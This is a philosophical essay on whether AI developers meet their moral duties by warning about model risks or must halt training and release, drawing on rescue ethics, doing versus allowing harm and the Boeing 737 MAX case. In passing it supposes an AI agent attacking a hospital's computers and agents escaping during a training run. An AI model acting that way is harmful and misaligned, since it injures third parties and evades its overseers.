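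Scanlon supports his view of Curious with a vaccine analogy from the philosopher Johann Frick. Suppose everyone receives a vaccine that works for 95 percent of people, and nobody can know in advance whom it will fail. It lowers each person's risk, so even the people it fails had some protection. Suppose instead that a random 95 percent receive a perfect vaccine and the rest get a placebo. On Scanlon's account, this second scheme does nothing for those who get the placebo. Inform Everyone resembles the imperfect vaccine, and Vivid Warning resembles the second scheme.

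Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, isn't persuaded. Before the draw, everyone in the lottery also has a 95 percent chance of protection, so it is unclear why the imperfect vaccine should count as protecting people better. She also points out that the warning made things worse for Curious, who would never have gone to the site without it. A closer analogy would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but causes fatal suicidal thoughts in 5 percent of the people who take it, and those people would surely have a complaint. Sometimes we can also tell in advance who will ignore a warning. For example, pointing out a contaminated biscuit to a two-year-old and telling her not to eat it does not protect her.

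Adults can be nearly as hard to warn. Stemplowska cites a report on the tsunami that forecasters expected to reach Sydney in February 2010. Despite widely broadcast warnings, hundreds of people waited for it on the beaches, and some swam out towards it. Some of these people may not have heard the warnings, but many probably had.

Her own account would leave far more people with a complaint. She assumes that causes outside our control determine what we choose, but argues that we may still hold people responsible for harm they bring on themselves when they show no regard for the undue burdens they impose on others. An example is a driver who texts at the wheel and expects a public hospital to treat him. Someone who makes an innocent mistake still has a complaint. Stemplowska (2013), in *Harmful Choices*, had already argued that choice matters because it lets people treat others as they should,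 or fail to.

Warning people can also matter for reasons other than preventing injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which officials can either issue warnings or remove hazardous waste in secret. Fewer people would be injured if the removal were secret, but they would have had no chance to avoid injury. Rahul Kumar, who defends Scanlon's approach, thinks the officials must issue the warnings, because everyone has reason to object if officials may hide important information when they decide the public can't handle it. This seems right, and it explains why people are entitled to a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning makes them safe.

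### What the waste case takes for granted

The officials in Scanlon's example can say a good deal in their own defence partly because of their situation. The waste already exists and leaving it would be worse, so they have to move it. They have taken many precautions besides issuing warnings. And residents can avoid the remaining danger by staying indoors for a short time.

Staying indoors is still a burden. Scanlon compares the waste policy with criminal punishment, which also makes certain choices dangerous to protect the public. Someone who obeys the criminal law gives up little that she was entitled to do, since most of what it forbids is wrong anyway, but residents who heed the officials give up the use of their own streets. The officials therefore have to show both that the removal is important enough to justify this and that they have done enough to protect people. A developer that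 warns people also asks them to go to some trouble because of what it is doing, and it has to justify that too.

### A user warned about a model's errors

Suppose a chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and someone uses it to prepare her tax return. Unlike the officials, who had to move the waste, the developer did not have to release the model. That difference matters less here because the user wants the tool. She benefits from having the choice, as a diner benefits from a menu, and she can accept some risk of error in return for quick help. She can also protect herself by checking the answers or doing without the chatbot, as people near the waste could by staying indoors.

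Whether the developer has taken other precautions is less certain. The climbing gym's waiver did not cover negligence, and by the same reasoning a notice about mistakes shouldn't cover faults that the developer could easily have removed, though how courts treat such notices is a separate matter. The user's clicking "Agree" when she signed up doesn't settle much either. Scanlon imagines clicking it to get rid of a software update, without reading the terms, and then wondering whether he has promised Bill Gates half his income for life. He isn't bound, because he could not reasonably have been expected to know that he was agreeing to that. When the stakes are very high, agreement may need to be explicit and conscious. A short notice might therefore cover a clumsy translation but not a fatal error in a drug dose.

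A notice must also help the user choose well. A user who is told only that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't know which answers to doubt, and if she has to check all of them, she loses much of the benefit of using it. Telling her that the model often gets tax thresholds wrong would be far more useful. The developer may also learn from its own research that most users never check. It would then know about its users roughly what Voorhoeve's officials know about the residents, and it should improve the notice or the model.

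On the Forfeiture View, this user has no complaint if she understood the notice, could easily have checked the answer and knowingly didn't. On the Value of Choice view, her complaint depends on whether the notice and the other safeguards would lead most people to avoid serious errors. Voorhoeve would also ask how strongly the product tempts people to trust it. Stemplowska would let the user keep her complaint if she had trusted the chatbot innocently. But on any of these views a user can accept a risk only for herself, so if she is a doctor who relies on the chatbot to choose a treatment, her patient has not accepted the risk.

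### A company warned about a cyber risk

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its next model will be very good at finding flaws in software. The hospital can't avoid the danger by declining to use the model, because an attacker may use it against the hospital. Whether the release is necessary therefore matters more. The developer may argue that attackers will soon have similar tools anyway and that hospitals need to prepare, but that argument depends on what its competitors would do if the developer halted.

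Other precautions can make a warning much more useful. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses early, which gave them time as well as a warning. A large bank with its own security team can use that time well. But a small hospital may have old equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies fixes, and then a warning leaves it few options. Even under the Forfeiture View, the warning does not count against a hospital that had no reasonable alternative. A warning can also be too general to act on. Hugging Face could not have used a statement that models were getting better at hacking to predict when or how the July break-in would happen.

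Companies also differ from Scanlon's residents in that ignoring a warning can endanger other people. *Values for victims and vectors of disease* (Kugelberg 2021) contrasts the waste case with COVID-19, in which people who went outside endangered others as well as themselves. A hospital that leaves a known flaw in its systems endangers its patients. If its managers ignore a clear warning that they could have acted on, the hospital may have little to complain of, but the managers cannot waive the patients' complaints.

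Kugelberg also argues that governments can justify a lockdown only if they do enough to help people live satisfactory lives under it. A developer can likewise help the companies it warns by giving them technical details, repair tools and time. With this help, a warning can put a capable company in a good enough position to protect itself. A company without the staff or money to respond may learn only that it is in danger.

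### A member of the public warned about a catastrophe

Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is a warning too, but it is hard to see how an ordinary reader could protect herself by heeding it, since she would have nowhere to shelter. She can stop using chatbots, but this won't noticeably reduce her chance of dying in the catastrophe. She can vote, protest or write to her representative, and if enough people do so, a government may act. But then her safety depends on government action, which she can't bring about on her own.

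Her position is closer to that of Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He lives under a flight path, wants none of the benefits of flying, and dies when aeroplane debris lands on him. Telling Jeb about the flight path wouldn't have helped him much unless he could reasonably move away. One argument for imposing the risk on him is that he too benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own aims. That may justify the small risk from air travel, but not anything like a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

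The waste case's other assumptions are also doubtful here. The waste was already in the ground, whereas a developer's next model will not exist unless the developer trains it. Other precautions may be in place, but halting is a further precaution, and the developer has to explain why it hasn't halted. Pachocki's argument that defenders will need much smarter models begins to explain this. If he is right, training them might be more like moving the waste than it seems. But then the need for the models, not the warning, would justify training them. Stemplowska makes this point with a town in a war zone that is too poor to put up a fence or warn anyone. If the town has to move its waste at once, a resident who is harmed may have no complaint, even though nobody gave her a chance to avoid the harm.

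The disagreement between Scanlon and his critics makes little difference to a member of the public who has no way to protect herself. On the Forfeiture View, she gives up nothing by hearing the warning, because she has no safe alternative to reject. On the Value of Choice view, the warning has not put her in a good enough position. On Voorhoeve's view, we should look only at what happens to her, which the warning doesn't change. She still has reason to want the warning, since concealment would treat her as someone who can't be trusted with the facts. But if a developer warns her and carries on, it removes only her objection to the secrecy, and she can still object to the danger.

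## When warning falls short of a duty to rescue

A person whose warning leaves others in danger may have done nothing wrong, because he may have been unable to do more. Whether he owed them more depends on what else he could have done and how much he would have had to sacrifice to do it. The simplest case is a bystander who did not create a danger but can warn people or stop it. A developer is not a bystander to its own models, and having created the danger probably makes its duty stricter. So if even a bystander would have to stop a danger, a developer that could stop it with no greater sacrifice has no better excuse for failing to.

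### The shout and the rope

A man standing on a pier beside a coil of rope sees a child drowning a few metres away. He shouts to her that the water is deep, then goes home. His warning was true and she heard it, but he has plainly failed her, because he could easily have thrown the rope.

A more useful shout would not be enough either. He might tell her about a ladder on the far side of the pier, which gives her a one-in-five chance of getting out. That would be the right thing to do if he had no rope. But he has one at his feet, and if he only shouts, he leaves her with a four-in-five chance of dying to save himself the trouble of throwing it. His duty is to prevent the drowning, so shouting counts only as far as it helps with that, however much it shows he cares.

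Sometimes a bystander's only duty is to shout. If a child is still in the shallows and will turn back when she hears him, shouting prevents the drowning as surely as throwing her a rope would. He can also call to a lifeguard who is closer and swims better, as long as he waits to see whether the lifeguard has heard.

A warning can fulfil a duty to rescue, but not if it leaves harm that the person warning could have prevented without unreasonable sacrifice. For example, a technician at a data centre might see a customer's AI agent attacking a hospital's computers. She has the authority to email the customer or disconnect the servers. The email is enough if the customer reads it at once and stops the agent, but if nobody replies, she has to disconnect the servers.

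### When the rope costs more than the shout

Suppose the rope is holding the man's boat, which will drift onto the rocks if he takes the rope. Most people would say he must take it anyway. Now suppose there is no rope, and he would have to swim through surf that drowns one rescuer in three. Few people would blame him for staying on the pier and shouting. How much a rescue would improve the child's chances also matters. He has more reason to sacrifice the boat if shouting gives her a 10 percent chance of survival than if it gives her 90 percent.

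A simple formula combines these considerations. Let L be the harm if the danger comes about, and p the probability that it does if nobody intervenes, so the expected harm is pL. A warning averts a share w of this harm and places a burden Cw on the agent. A halt averts a share s and places a burden Ch on the agent. Let k be the weight of harm to others under the duty, relative to the agent's own burden.

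After a warning, the expected harm that remains is (1 − w)pL, and after a halt it is (1 − s)pL. Weighting that harm by k and adding the agent's cost gives a total of Cw + k(1 − w)pL for the warning and Ch + k(1 − s)pL for the halt. The duty requires a halt when the halt has the lower total, which simplifies to:

k(s − w)pL > Ch − Cw

The left side is the extra harm that a halt would prevent, weighted by k, and the right side is the extra loss it would cause the agent. Both sides need the same unit, so a loss of 1 is as bad for the agent as dying. If k is 1, the agent must count a stranger's loss as heavily as his own, which is close to Singer's strong principle. A more modest duty to rescue has a much lower k.

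The formula resembles a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Some lawyers want to favor the victim by allowing a person to impose a risk only if the precaution would cost much more than the expected harm. Simons argues in *Negligence* that this standard is indeterminate if safety and cost have no common measure, because nobody can tell whether one is much weightier than the other. If they do have a common measure, he argues, the standard is irrational, because people should choose whichever is weightier, however small the difference.

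This objection to k fails because the two sides of the formula show only how bad each loss is for the person who suffers it, not how much each interest should count in the decision. The weight k determines how much of their own good an agent must give up for strangers. Nobody can measure k, and reasonable people disagree about it, so the formula can't settle close cases. It is more useful for showing what someone would have to believe about k to defend giving only a warning.

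### A one percent chance of ten thousand deaths

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. A warning reaches 90 percent of the people at risk, half of those believe it, and 40 percent of the believers can act on it. The warning averts 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent, of the expected deaths. Halting the system is 95 percent effective, so it averts 95 expected deaths, 77 more than the warning.

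If k is 1, the duty requires a halt unless halting would be worse for the agent than warning by the equivalent of at least 77 deaths, which is extremely demanding. Someone who thinks that a bystander need not die to save 77 strangers must set k no higher than 1/77. But even if k is 1/100, the agent would have to accept any extra sacrifice up to about three-quarters as bad for him as his own death. For most people, losing a boat or a job is not nearly that bad.

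The agent could try to improve the warning instead of halting. The table gives the result of improving one or more parts of the warning and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Warning | Deaths the warning averts, out of 100 | Further deaths a halt would avert |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 18 | 77 |
| Reaches everyone | 20 | 75 |
| Convinces everyone it reaches | 36 | 59 |
| Reaches and convinces everyone | 40 | 55 |
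| All believers can act on it | 45 | 50 |

More publicity achieves very little here. Even if everyone hears the warning and believes it, 60 of the 100 expected deaths remain, because most people cannot protect themselves. Giving those who believe the warning a way to protect themselves helps more than any other single improvement, but a halt would still prevent 50 more deaths.

A warning may also persuade somebody else to halt the danger, as the shout to the lifeguard did. If there is a 30 percent chance that a government will respond with an equally effective halt, the warning averts about 41 expected deaths (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 18), compared with 18 if there were no such chance. This is a reason to warn people who have the power to stop the danger as well as those who might suffer from it. The agent's own halt would still avert about 54 more deaths than the warning.

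The agent can also both halt the system and warn people. A halt leaves five expected deaths, and a warning that averts 18 percent of those would prevent about one more. Since warnings usually take little effort, an agent who halts the system will often have to warn people about the remaining risk too.

### What the formula leaves out

Expected deaths don't show how the harm is distributed. Simons quotes an example from Clayton Gillette and James Krier, in which someone must choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths scattered across a country and a 1 in 1,200 chance of nearly destroying a city of 100,000. The scattered deaths have the higher expected toll, 100 against about 83, but one could reasonably prefer that risk to losing a whole city. This concern is extreme when a danger might kill everyone. The formula also leaves out whether the people at risk accepted the danger and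 whether they share in its benefits, and Simons thinks both should affect the judgment.

Ch covers only the burden on the agent. If halting a project would delay a medicine, the resulting deaths are harm to others, and one should subtract them from the deaths that the halt averts. Simons gives an example that suggests caution about this subtraction. Amy speeds to hospital with a child she reasonably believes needs emergency care. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting because missing it would delay a new health system, which might lead to several deaths. Simons thinks that Amy is permitted to impose the risk on other road users but Beatrice is not, even though Beatrice might save more people. His example concerns people who create a danger, so it applies more naturally to a developer that cites future cures than to a bystander.

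Two further omissions matter for developers. An agent who is the source of a danger may have to assign a higher k to other people's harm. Competitors may also reduce s by creating the same danger after the halt.

### Choosing the lesser rescue at the same price

If halting and warning require the same sacrifice from the agent, the right side of the formula is zero. He then has a duty to halt the system rather than warn about it whenever halting prevents more harm, however small k is. But the formula leaves out the option of doing neither, and sometimes both rescues require so much sacrifice that the agent may refuse. It seems odd that he could then be allowed to do nothing but forbidden to give a warning that would do some good.

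The philosopher Joe Horton calls this the All or Nothing Problem. Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), illustrates it with a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. You may do nothing, because morality doesn't require you to give up your arms. It seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that someone who won't save both ought to save neither. That is very hard to believe, because it would discourage that person from saving a child's life.

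Horton's answer depends on what the rescuer is willing to do. Someone who is willing to give up his arms for one child can't use the loss of his arms as an excuse for leaving the other, so he ought to save both. If he isn't going to save both, he ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer objects that if being willing to make a sacrifice turns it into a duty, nobody who makes one goes beyond duty. Pummer also objects that Horton's answer requires less of selfish people, since someone who was willing to help but finally kept his arms would have acted wrongly, while someone who never considered helping would have done nothing wrong.

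Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". In his clearest counterexample, there are two buttons. The first saves a hundred children, and the second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. You may refuse to press either, but pressing the first would be wrong because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that he must let the hundred die.

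Pummer concludes that you ought to save both children or neither, but that if you aren't going to save both, you may still save one. Saving one is wrong only because you have no justification for leaving the other behind. Doing nothing is permissible because you are justified in refusing to sacrifice your arms, but saving one can still be better. Pummer's answer seems more plausible than Horton's because it doesn't make what you owe depend on how generous you feel.

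Pummer thinks the next best act is not always acceptable. Suppose you could give up both your arms to save one child's left arm, or make the same sacrifice to save that arm and another child's life. Ignoring the second child might be so disrespectful that, if you won't save her, you ought to keep your arms. Choosing the worse rescue can also be wrong even if the better one wouldn't save all the same people. If the same sacrifice could save either one child or five others, Pummer thinks it is wrong to save the one. This matters for warnings because the people who can act on a warning may not be the people a halt would protect.

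The argument depends on the rescuer losing the same thing whether she saves one victim or both. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that when a rescuer runs into a collapsing building, only her interest in keeping her arms entitles her to refuse. Once she gives them up, she has no excuse for leaving the second victim. If saving the second victim also meant losing her legs, she would have a further excuse. A review of Pummer's later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his distinction between reasons that help make an act a duty and reasons that only help make it permissible. The loss of her legs would give the rescuer a new reason of the second kind. Losing a pair of shoes would too, but such a weak reason would hardly excuse leaving someone to die.

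Horton's problem therefore applies directly to a developer only when halting requires little more sacrifice than warning. This may be the case when a company has a replacement nearly ready. If GPT-6.2 Astra was already well advanced when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, releasing GPT-6.1 with a warning instead might have spared the company little, and choosing that lesser protection would have been hard to defend. But a developer that unilaterally halted all frontier training could lose its customers and its place among the leading companies. That loss still matters even if the developer was already willing to publish a warning.

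A developer also gives up far less by issuing a warning than Horton's rescuer, who would lose both arms, so staying silent is rarely permissible. Pummer thinks that if you could save the children without sacrificing anything, you ought to save both, and if you weren't going to save both, you ought to save one. A developer that wrongly refuses to halt is therefore usually required to warn, not just permitted to.

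### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor was faulty, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and it severely criticises both Boeing and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it quotes extensively from both organisations' documents.

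Boeing and the FAA first responded with warnings, while the aircraft kept flying. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines and crews a bulletin directing them to existing procedures for a fault of this kind. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that the fault could lead to "possible impact with terrain". Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA later explained that it had deleted the name from its draft because an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, and most crews first learned of it then.

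On 3 December the FAA forecast that, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA did not ground the fleet. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the total to 387. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

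Officials gave several reasons for letting the aircraft fly after the first crash. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, and his colleagues described the accident to congressional leaders as a "one-off". Bahrami later told the committee's staff that pilots were "part of the system" and that work on a software fix had started immediately. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson testified that officials hadn't known the root cause, but he later wrote that after the Lion Air crash they knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. When the forecast became public in December 2019, the FAA said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

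The Los Angeles Times' *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing 737 Max crashes without a fix* (2019) reports a forecast of 15 crashes alongside the FAA's failure to ground the aircraft until after the second crash. But the forecast could also support issuing only a warning. It assumed 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years without a fix, which nobody proposed, and works out at about one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would be expected to have 0.03 crashes and about five deaths. An official who trusted those figures might in good faith have thought a warning was enough until the software was ready, given the disruption of grounding the whole fleet.

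The figures depended on a guess about how well the warning would work. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 flight crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds to a "cacophony" of alarms. If only 90 did, the risk would be ten times as high, with more than 50 expected deaths before July. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes how an analyst produced a similar figure for a different fault by asking several FAA pilots, getting wildly different answers, and settling on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate.

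There was evidence against such optimism before the second crash. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this, but the FAA did know how little the aircraft had flown. About 240 were in service when the Lion Air flight crashed, 17 months after the first passenger flight, so the fleet had flown for fewer than 350 aircraft-years. One crash is weak evidence for an accident rate, but a forecast of one crash in 9,600 years required very high confidence in two short documents.

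Simons notes that people who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how risky it looked beforehand, so the second crash doesn't by itself prove that the FAA chose badly in December. The stronger criticism is that the FAA relied on its warning without testing whether crews could act on it. Reaching and convincing pilots was relatively easy, but they then had to identify the fault amid several alarms and correct it within seconds. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was insufficient because it did not explain MCAS or require training on it. The passengers, who would die if the crew failed, could do nothing once on board.

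Better training would have made the warning more effective, and the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until crews had completed that training. But in January 2019 Boeing proposed only that pilots review written material about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate this plan, though it doubted that reading the material would be enough.

After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA still resisted grounding the aircraft. By 12 March, aviation authorities in ten countries, including China, Britain and France, had done so. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis to order a grounding. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, which allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded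 the fleet at 3 p.m. on 13 March, citing this new evidence and refined satellite data. Later investigations identified seven safety issues that contributed to the two accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

Elwell was waiting for data to show that the aircraft was unsafe, but the FAA did not need to know the cause of the crash to justify a temporary halt. Two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. The FAA could have grounded the others on 11 March and let them fly again if the satellite data had pointed to a different cause. Airlines would have had to cancel flights for a few days, but that was a small loss compared with the risk of a third crash while investigators looked for the cause.

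## Why ending one's own dangerous activity is not a rescue

A truck is heading for a crossing where several children are in the road. A passer-by shouts to them, which may be all he can do, and nobody would blame him for not throwing himself under the wheels to slow the truck. The driver also sees the children and sounds her horn, but she keeps her foot on the accelerator because she is late with a delivery. Her horn may save as many children as his shout, but people would judge her very differently, because she could brake. If she did brake, nobody would call it a rescue, because she would only have stopped endangering the children herself.

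The driver's duty to brake is a duty not to harm, and it doesn't have the same limits as a duty to rescue. A rescuer may refuse to give up his arms because they are his, and a stranger has no right to them just because she needs them. But the children aren't asking the driver for anything of hers. If she refuses to brake because she would lose the delivery contract, she is making them risk their lives so that she can keep it. Most people would say that she must even swerve into a wall, though it might kill her, rather than drive through the children. The passer-by doesn't have to take that risk to save them.

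The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar point about a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later asked what would follow if he could also divert it onto himself. She argued that if he wouldn't do that, he may not divert it onto a stranger, just as someone who would rather keep his own money may not steal a wallet to give to charity. One critic replies that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice but still gives the bystander a strong reason to minimise deaths. The driver can't use this reply, because driving on doesn't minimise deaths.

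### Doing harm by failing to stop

On Foot's account, starting a harmful chain of events or keeping one going counts as doing harm. The driver set the truck moving and keeps it going by pressing the accelerator, so she does harm by not braking, even though not braking is an omission.

Quinn reaches the same verdict about someone who never touches the controls. A passenger on a train is on her way to save some drowning people when she sees a person tied to the track ahead. She can stop the train but chooses not to, because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks she kills the person on the track, since the train is acting as her agent. If she had left it running for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, she would only have let the person die.

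On Woollard's account, a person does harm when an unbroken series of "substantial facts" leads from her behaviour to an effect on another person's body or belongings. A truck's moving and then striking someone are substantial facts. The fact that nobody stopped the truck is normally a condition for the harm and not part of the series. The passer-by is connected to the children's deaths only by a condition of this kind.

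Removing a barrier is harder to classify. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan tried to clarify the distinction between killing and letting die, though he suspected that the intuitions behind it were less well grounded than one would like. Pulling the net from under a falling man seems like killing him. But a client who phones to stop his accountant from mistakenly giving a tenth of his income to a starving village seems only to let the villagers die. McMahan explains the difference by arguing that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided it herself and it either needs further effort from her or hasn't yet begun to work.

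Strangely, this test seems to imply that a developer merely allows harm when it switches off the filter blocking dangerous requests to its model, because the developer provided the filter and has to keep running it. The test has a similar difficulty with a hangman who owns the trapdoor he releases. Samuel Rickless points out that the man on the gallows faced no threat until the hangman acted. The filter likewise protects people only from the developer's own model, so a developer that switches it off is more like someone who unmuzzles her own dangerous dog than like the client who keeps his money.

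### Undoing a danger one has created

Sometimes the person who created a danger has already finished acting. Jason Hanna imagines that a woman poisoned a teapot this morning and that a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she won't be killing him then, but she will be letting her earlier act become a killing. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh calls this letting oneself do harm.

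Hanna's variations on a poisoning case suggest that failing to prevent harm from one's own earlier act is worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. Suppose a woman who has poisoned someone's tea has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn her victim, although she would save fewer people. Now suppose two people will drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems she may not do this, even to undo her own poisoning. A developer whose released model is dangerous would therefore have a special duty to deal with it, but that duty would not justify endangering other people with a more powerful model to do so.

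Ingmar Persson finds it self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone's. This would be a fair criticism if the poisoner's motive were to keep her record clean. But she put her victim in danger, which gives him a complaint against her that the strangers in the pond do not have. Her intent makes little difference here, since Unruh notes that the verdicts seem the same if the agent was merely careless. Unruh also argues that companies and governments can let themselves do harm, since they remain the same agents as their members change. A new chief executive therefore inherits a developer's duty to deal with the models it released under the previous one.

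### Training, releasing and recalling a model

A developer that continues a dangerous training run is like a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator, because it started the run and supplies the chips and electricity that sustain it. If an agent in the run breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer has done harm on Foot's account, and probably on Quinn's too if it let the run continue because it wanted the finished model. The two accounts may differ on OpenAI's incident in September, when the automatic shutdown failed. If someone had been harmed before the run ended, Quinn might have said that staff who were trying to stop it had only allowed the harm, while Foot would still have traced the harm to a run that OpenAI started.

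Releasing a model starts a new chain of events, and what counts as failing to recall it depends on how the developer released it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is still supplying every answer it gives. Describing this as "failing to recall" the model is misleading, because the developer is continuing to provide it and must justify doing so as strictly as the original release. If the developer has published the weights, its position is much closer to the poisoner's. It can't retrieve the copies, but it can warn people and help them protect themselves.

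Unruh describes an agent who knows that she may soon start something harmful and that a button would let her stop it. The agent can disable the button in advance. Unruh argues that if people ought to reverse their wrongful acts when they can, it seems equally plausible that they ought not to deprive themselves of the chance. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its chance to withdraw the model, so it needs to be much more confident in the model than a developer that can still withdraw it.

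Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. Hospitals may rely on it to find flaws in their software, while criminals use it to attack other hospitals. Hanna describes a similar case, in which an agent has wrongly saved five people by a method that is about to kill one, and can still undo both the rescue and the threat. Hanna thinks the agent must undo them. Unruh replies that the five are now safe and that the agent may not put them back in danger. A developer can often avoid this choice by cutting off the attackers first and giving hospitals enough notice to find a substitute.

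### Two objections about who does the harm

A developer may object that training a model does not in itself hurt anyone, which is often true. If a model would be dangerous only after release, and the developer can keep it secure and is really prepared to withhold it, the duty not to harm requires a halt before release, not before training. Similarly, a haulier may load a truck with faulty brakes as long as it stays in the depot. But the objection fails if agents could escape during the training run or thieves could take the weights. It is also weak if the developer knows it will find it very hard to withhold the model after spending billions on training.

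Another objection is that criminals, not the developer, would do the harm. Barry and Øverland's work suggests a partial answer. They treat enabling harm as a third category between doing and allowing it. A person enables harm when something they did helps explain it but no complete causal process connects the two. They argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Their main examples involve removing barriers, but supplying a powerful hacking tool to strangers seems at least as serious. A developer would then have a somewhat weaker excuse than a bystander for failing to prevent misuse, and a weaker one still for harm that its own AI agents cause.

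When a model causes harm that nobody asked for, no criminal stands between the developer and the victim. One could try to treat the model as the third party. Woollard has argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has not yet settled. But in other industries, people don't excuse a maker on the grounds that its product did the damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that the public is the group most vulnerable to aviation failures and drug side effects, but that engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear the main responsibility for preventing them.

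### When imposing a risk is justified

Someone might still object that every useful activity endangers somebody. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may lead to harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is so hard to justify, it seems that we should do as little as possible. One could reply that our acts are just as likely to cause distant benefits, but they argue that doing good lacks the special weight of doing harm (described in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Unruh's answer is that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises someone's risk beforehand. A trip to the shops has no predictable effect on anyone in the year 3000. Training a model that one believes to be dangerous does raise people's risk, but so does driving a truck carefully. The duty not to harm therefore needs some account of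 which risks are acceptable.

Cost-benefit analysis permits a risk when further precautions would cost more than they are worth. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) contrasts this with two stricter standards. The feasibility standard requires people to reduce significant risks as far as they can without destroying the activity. The safe-level standard requires them to keep reducing risks until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever this costs.

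Suppose releasing a model would give each of 10,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. A three-month halt would halve the risk but cost the developer $200 million. If a life is valued at $5 million, a figure Keating uses as an illustration, preventing five expected deaths is worth $25 million, so cost-benefit analysis rejects the halt. The feasibility standard requires the halt if the business can survive the loss. The safe-level standard also requires it, and would keep the model off the market afterwards if the remaining one-in-two-thousand risk of death were still significant.

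Keating defends the stricter standards by arguing that cost-benefit analysis treats society as one person. Someone may sensibly give up a limb to save her own life, but crippling one person so that others can profit is different. He also thinks avoiding harm matters more than conferring benefits. Death and disability take away basic powers that people need to lead their own lives, and few benefits add anything comparable. The developer's $200 million and the ten deaths are therefore not interchangeable, even at a generous price per life.

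Fried's *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) is the main challenge to such views. She argues that philosophers who reject cost-benefit analysis usually say that people must not cause serious harm by breaching a duty of care, but either don't say what the duty requires or describe something very like weighing costs and benefits. She also argues that they rely too heavily on examples with identifiable victims and certain deaths, and that their intuitions fail in ordinary cases of risk. In the truck example, too, everyone knows what the driver should do when children are in front of her, but this doesn't show how fast she may drive on an empty road.

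Keating offers distinct tests, as the $200 million example shows, so Fried's charge that there is no alternative seems too strong. But someone still has to decide which risks are "significant", and that seems hard to do without considering what people gain by taking them. Fried is also right that whether people may impose a risk is a separate question from who should pay for the damage. A developer that promises to compensate victims has still not shown that it may impose the risk. She also treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts. Similarly, a developer has to justify training this particular model with these precautions, and can't do so by defending AI research in general.

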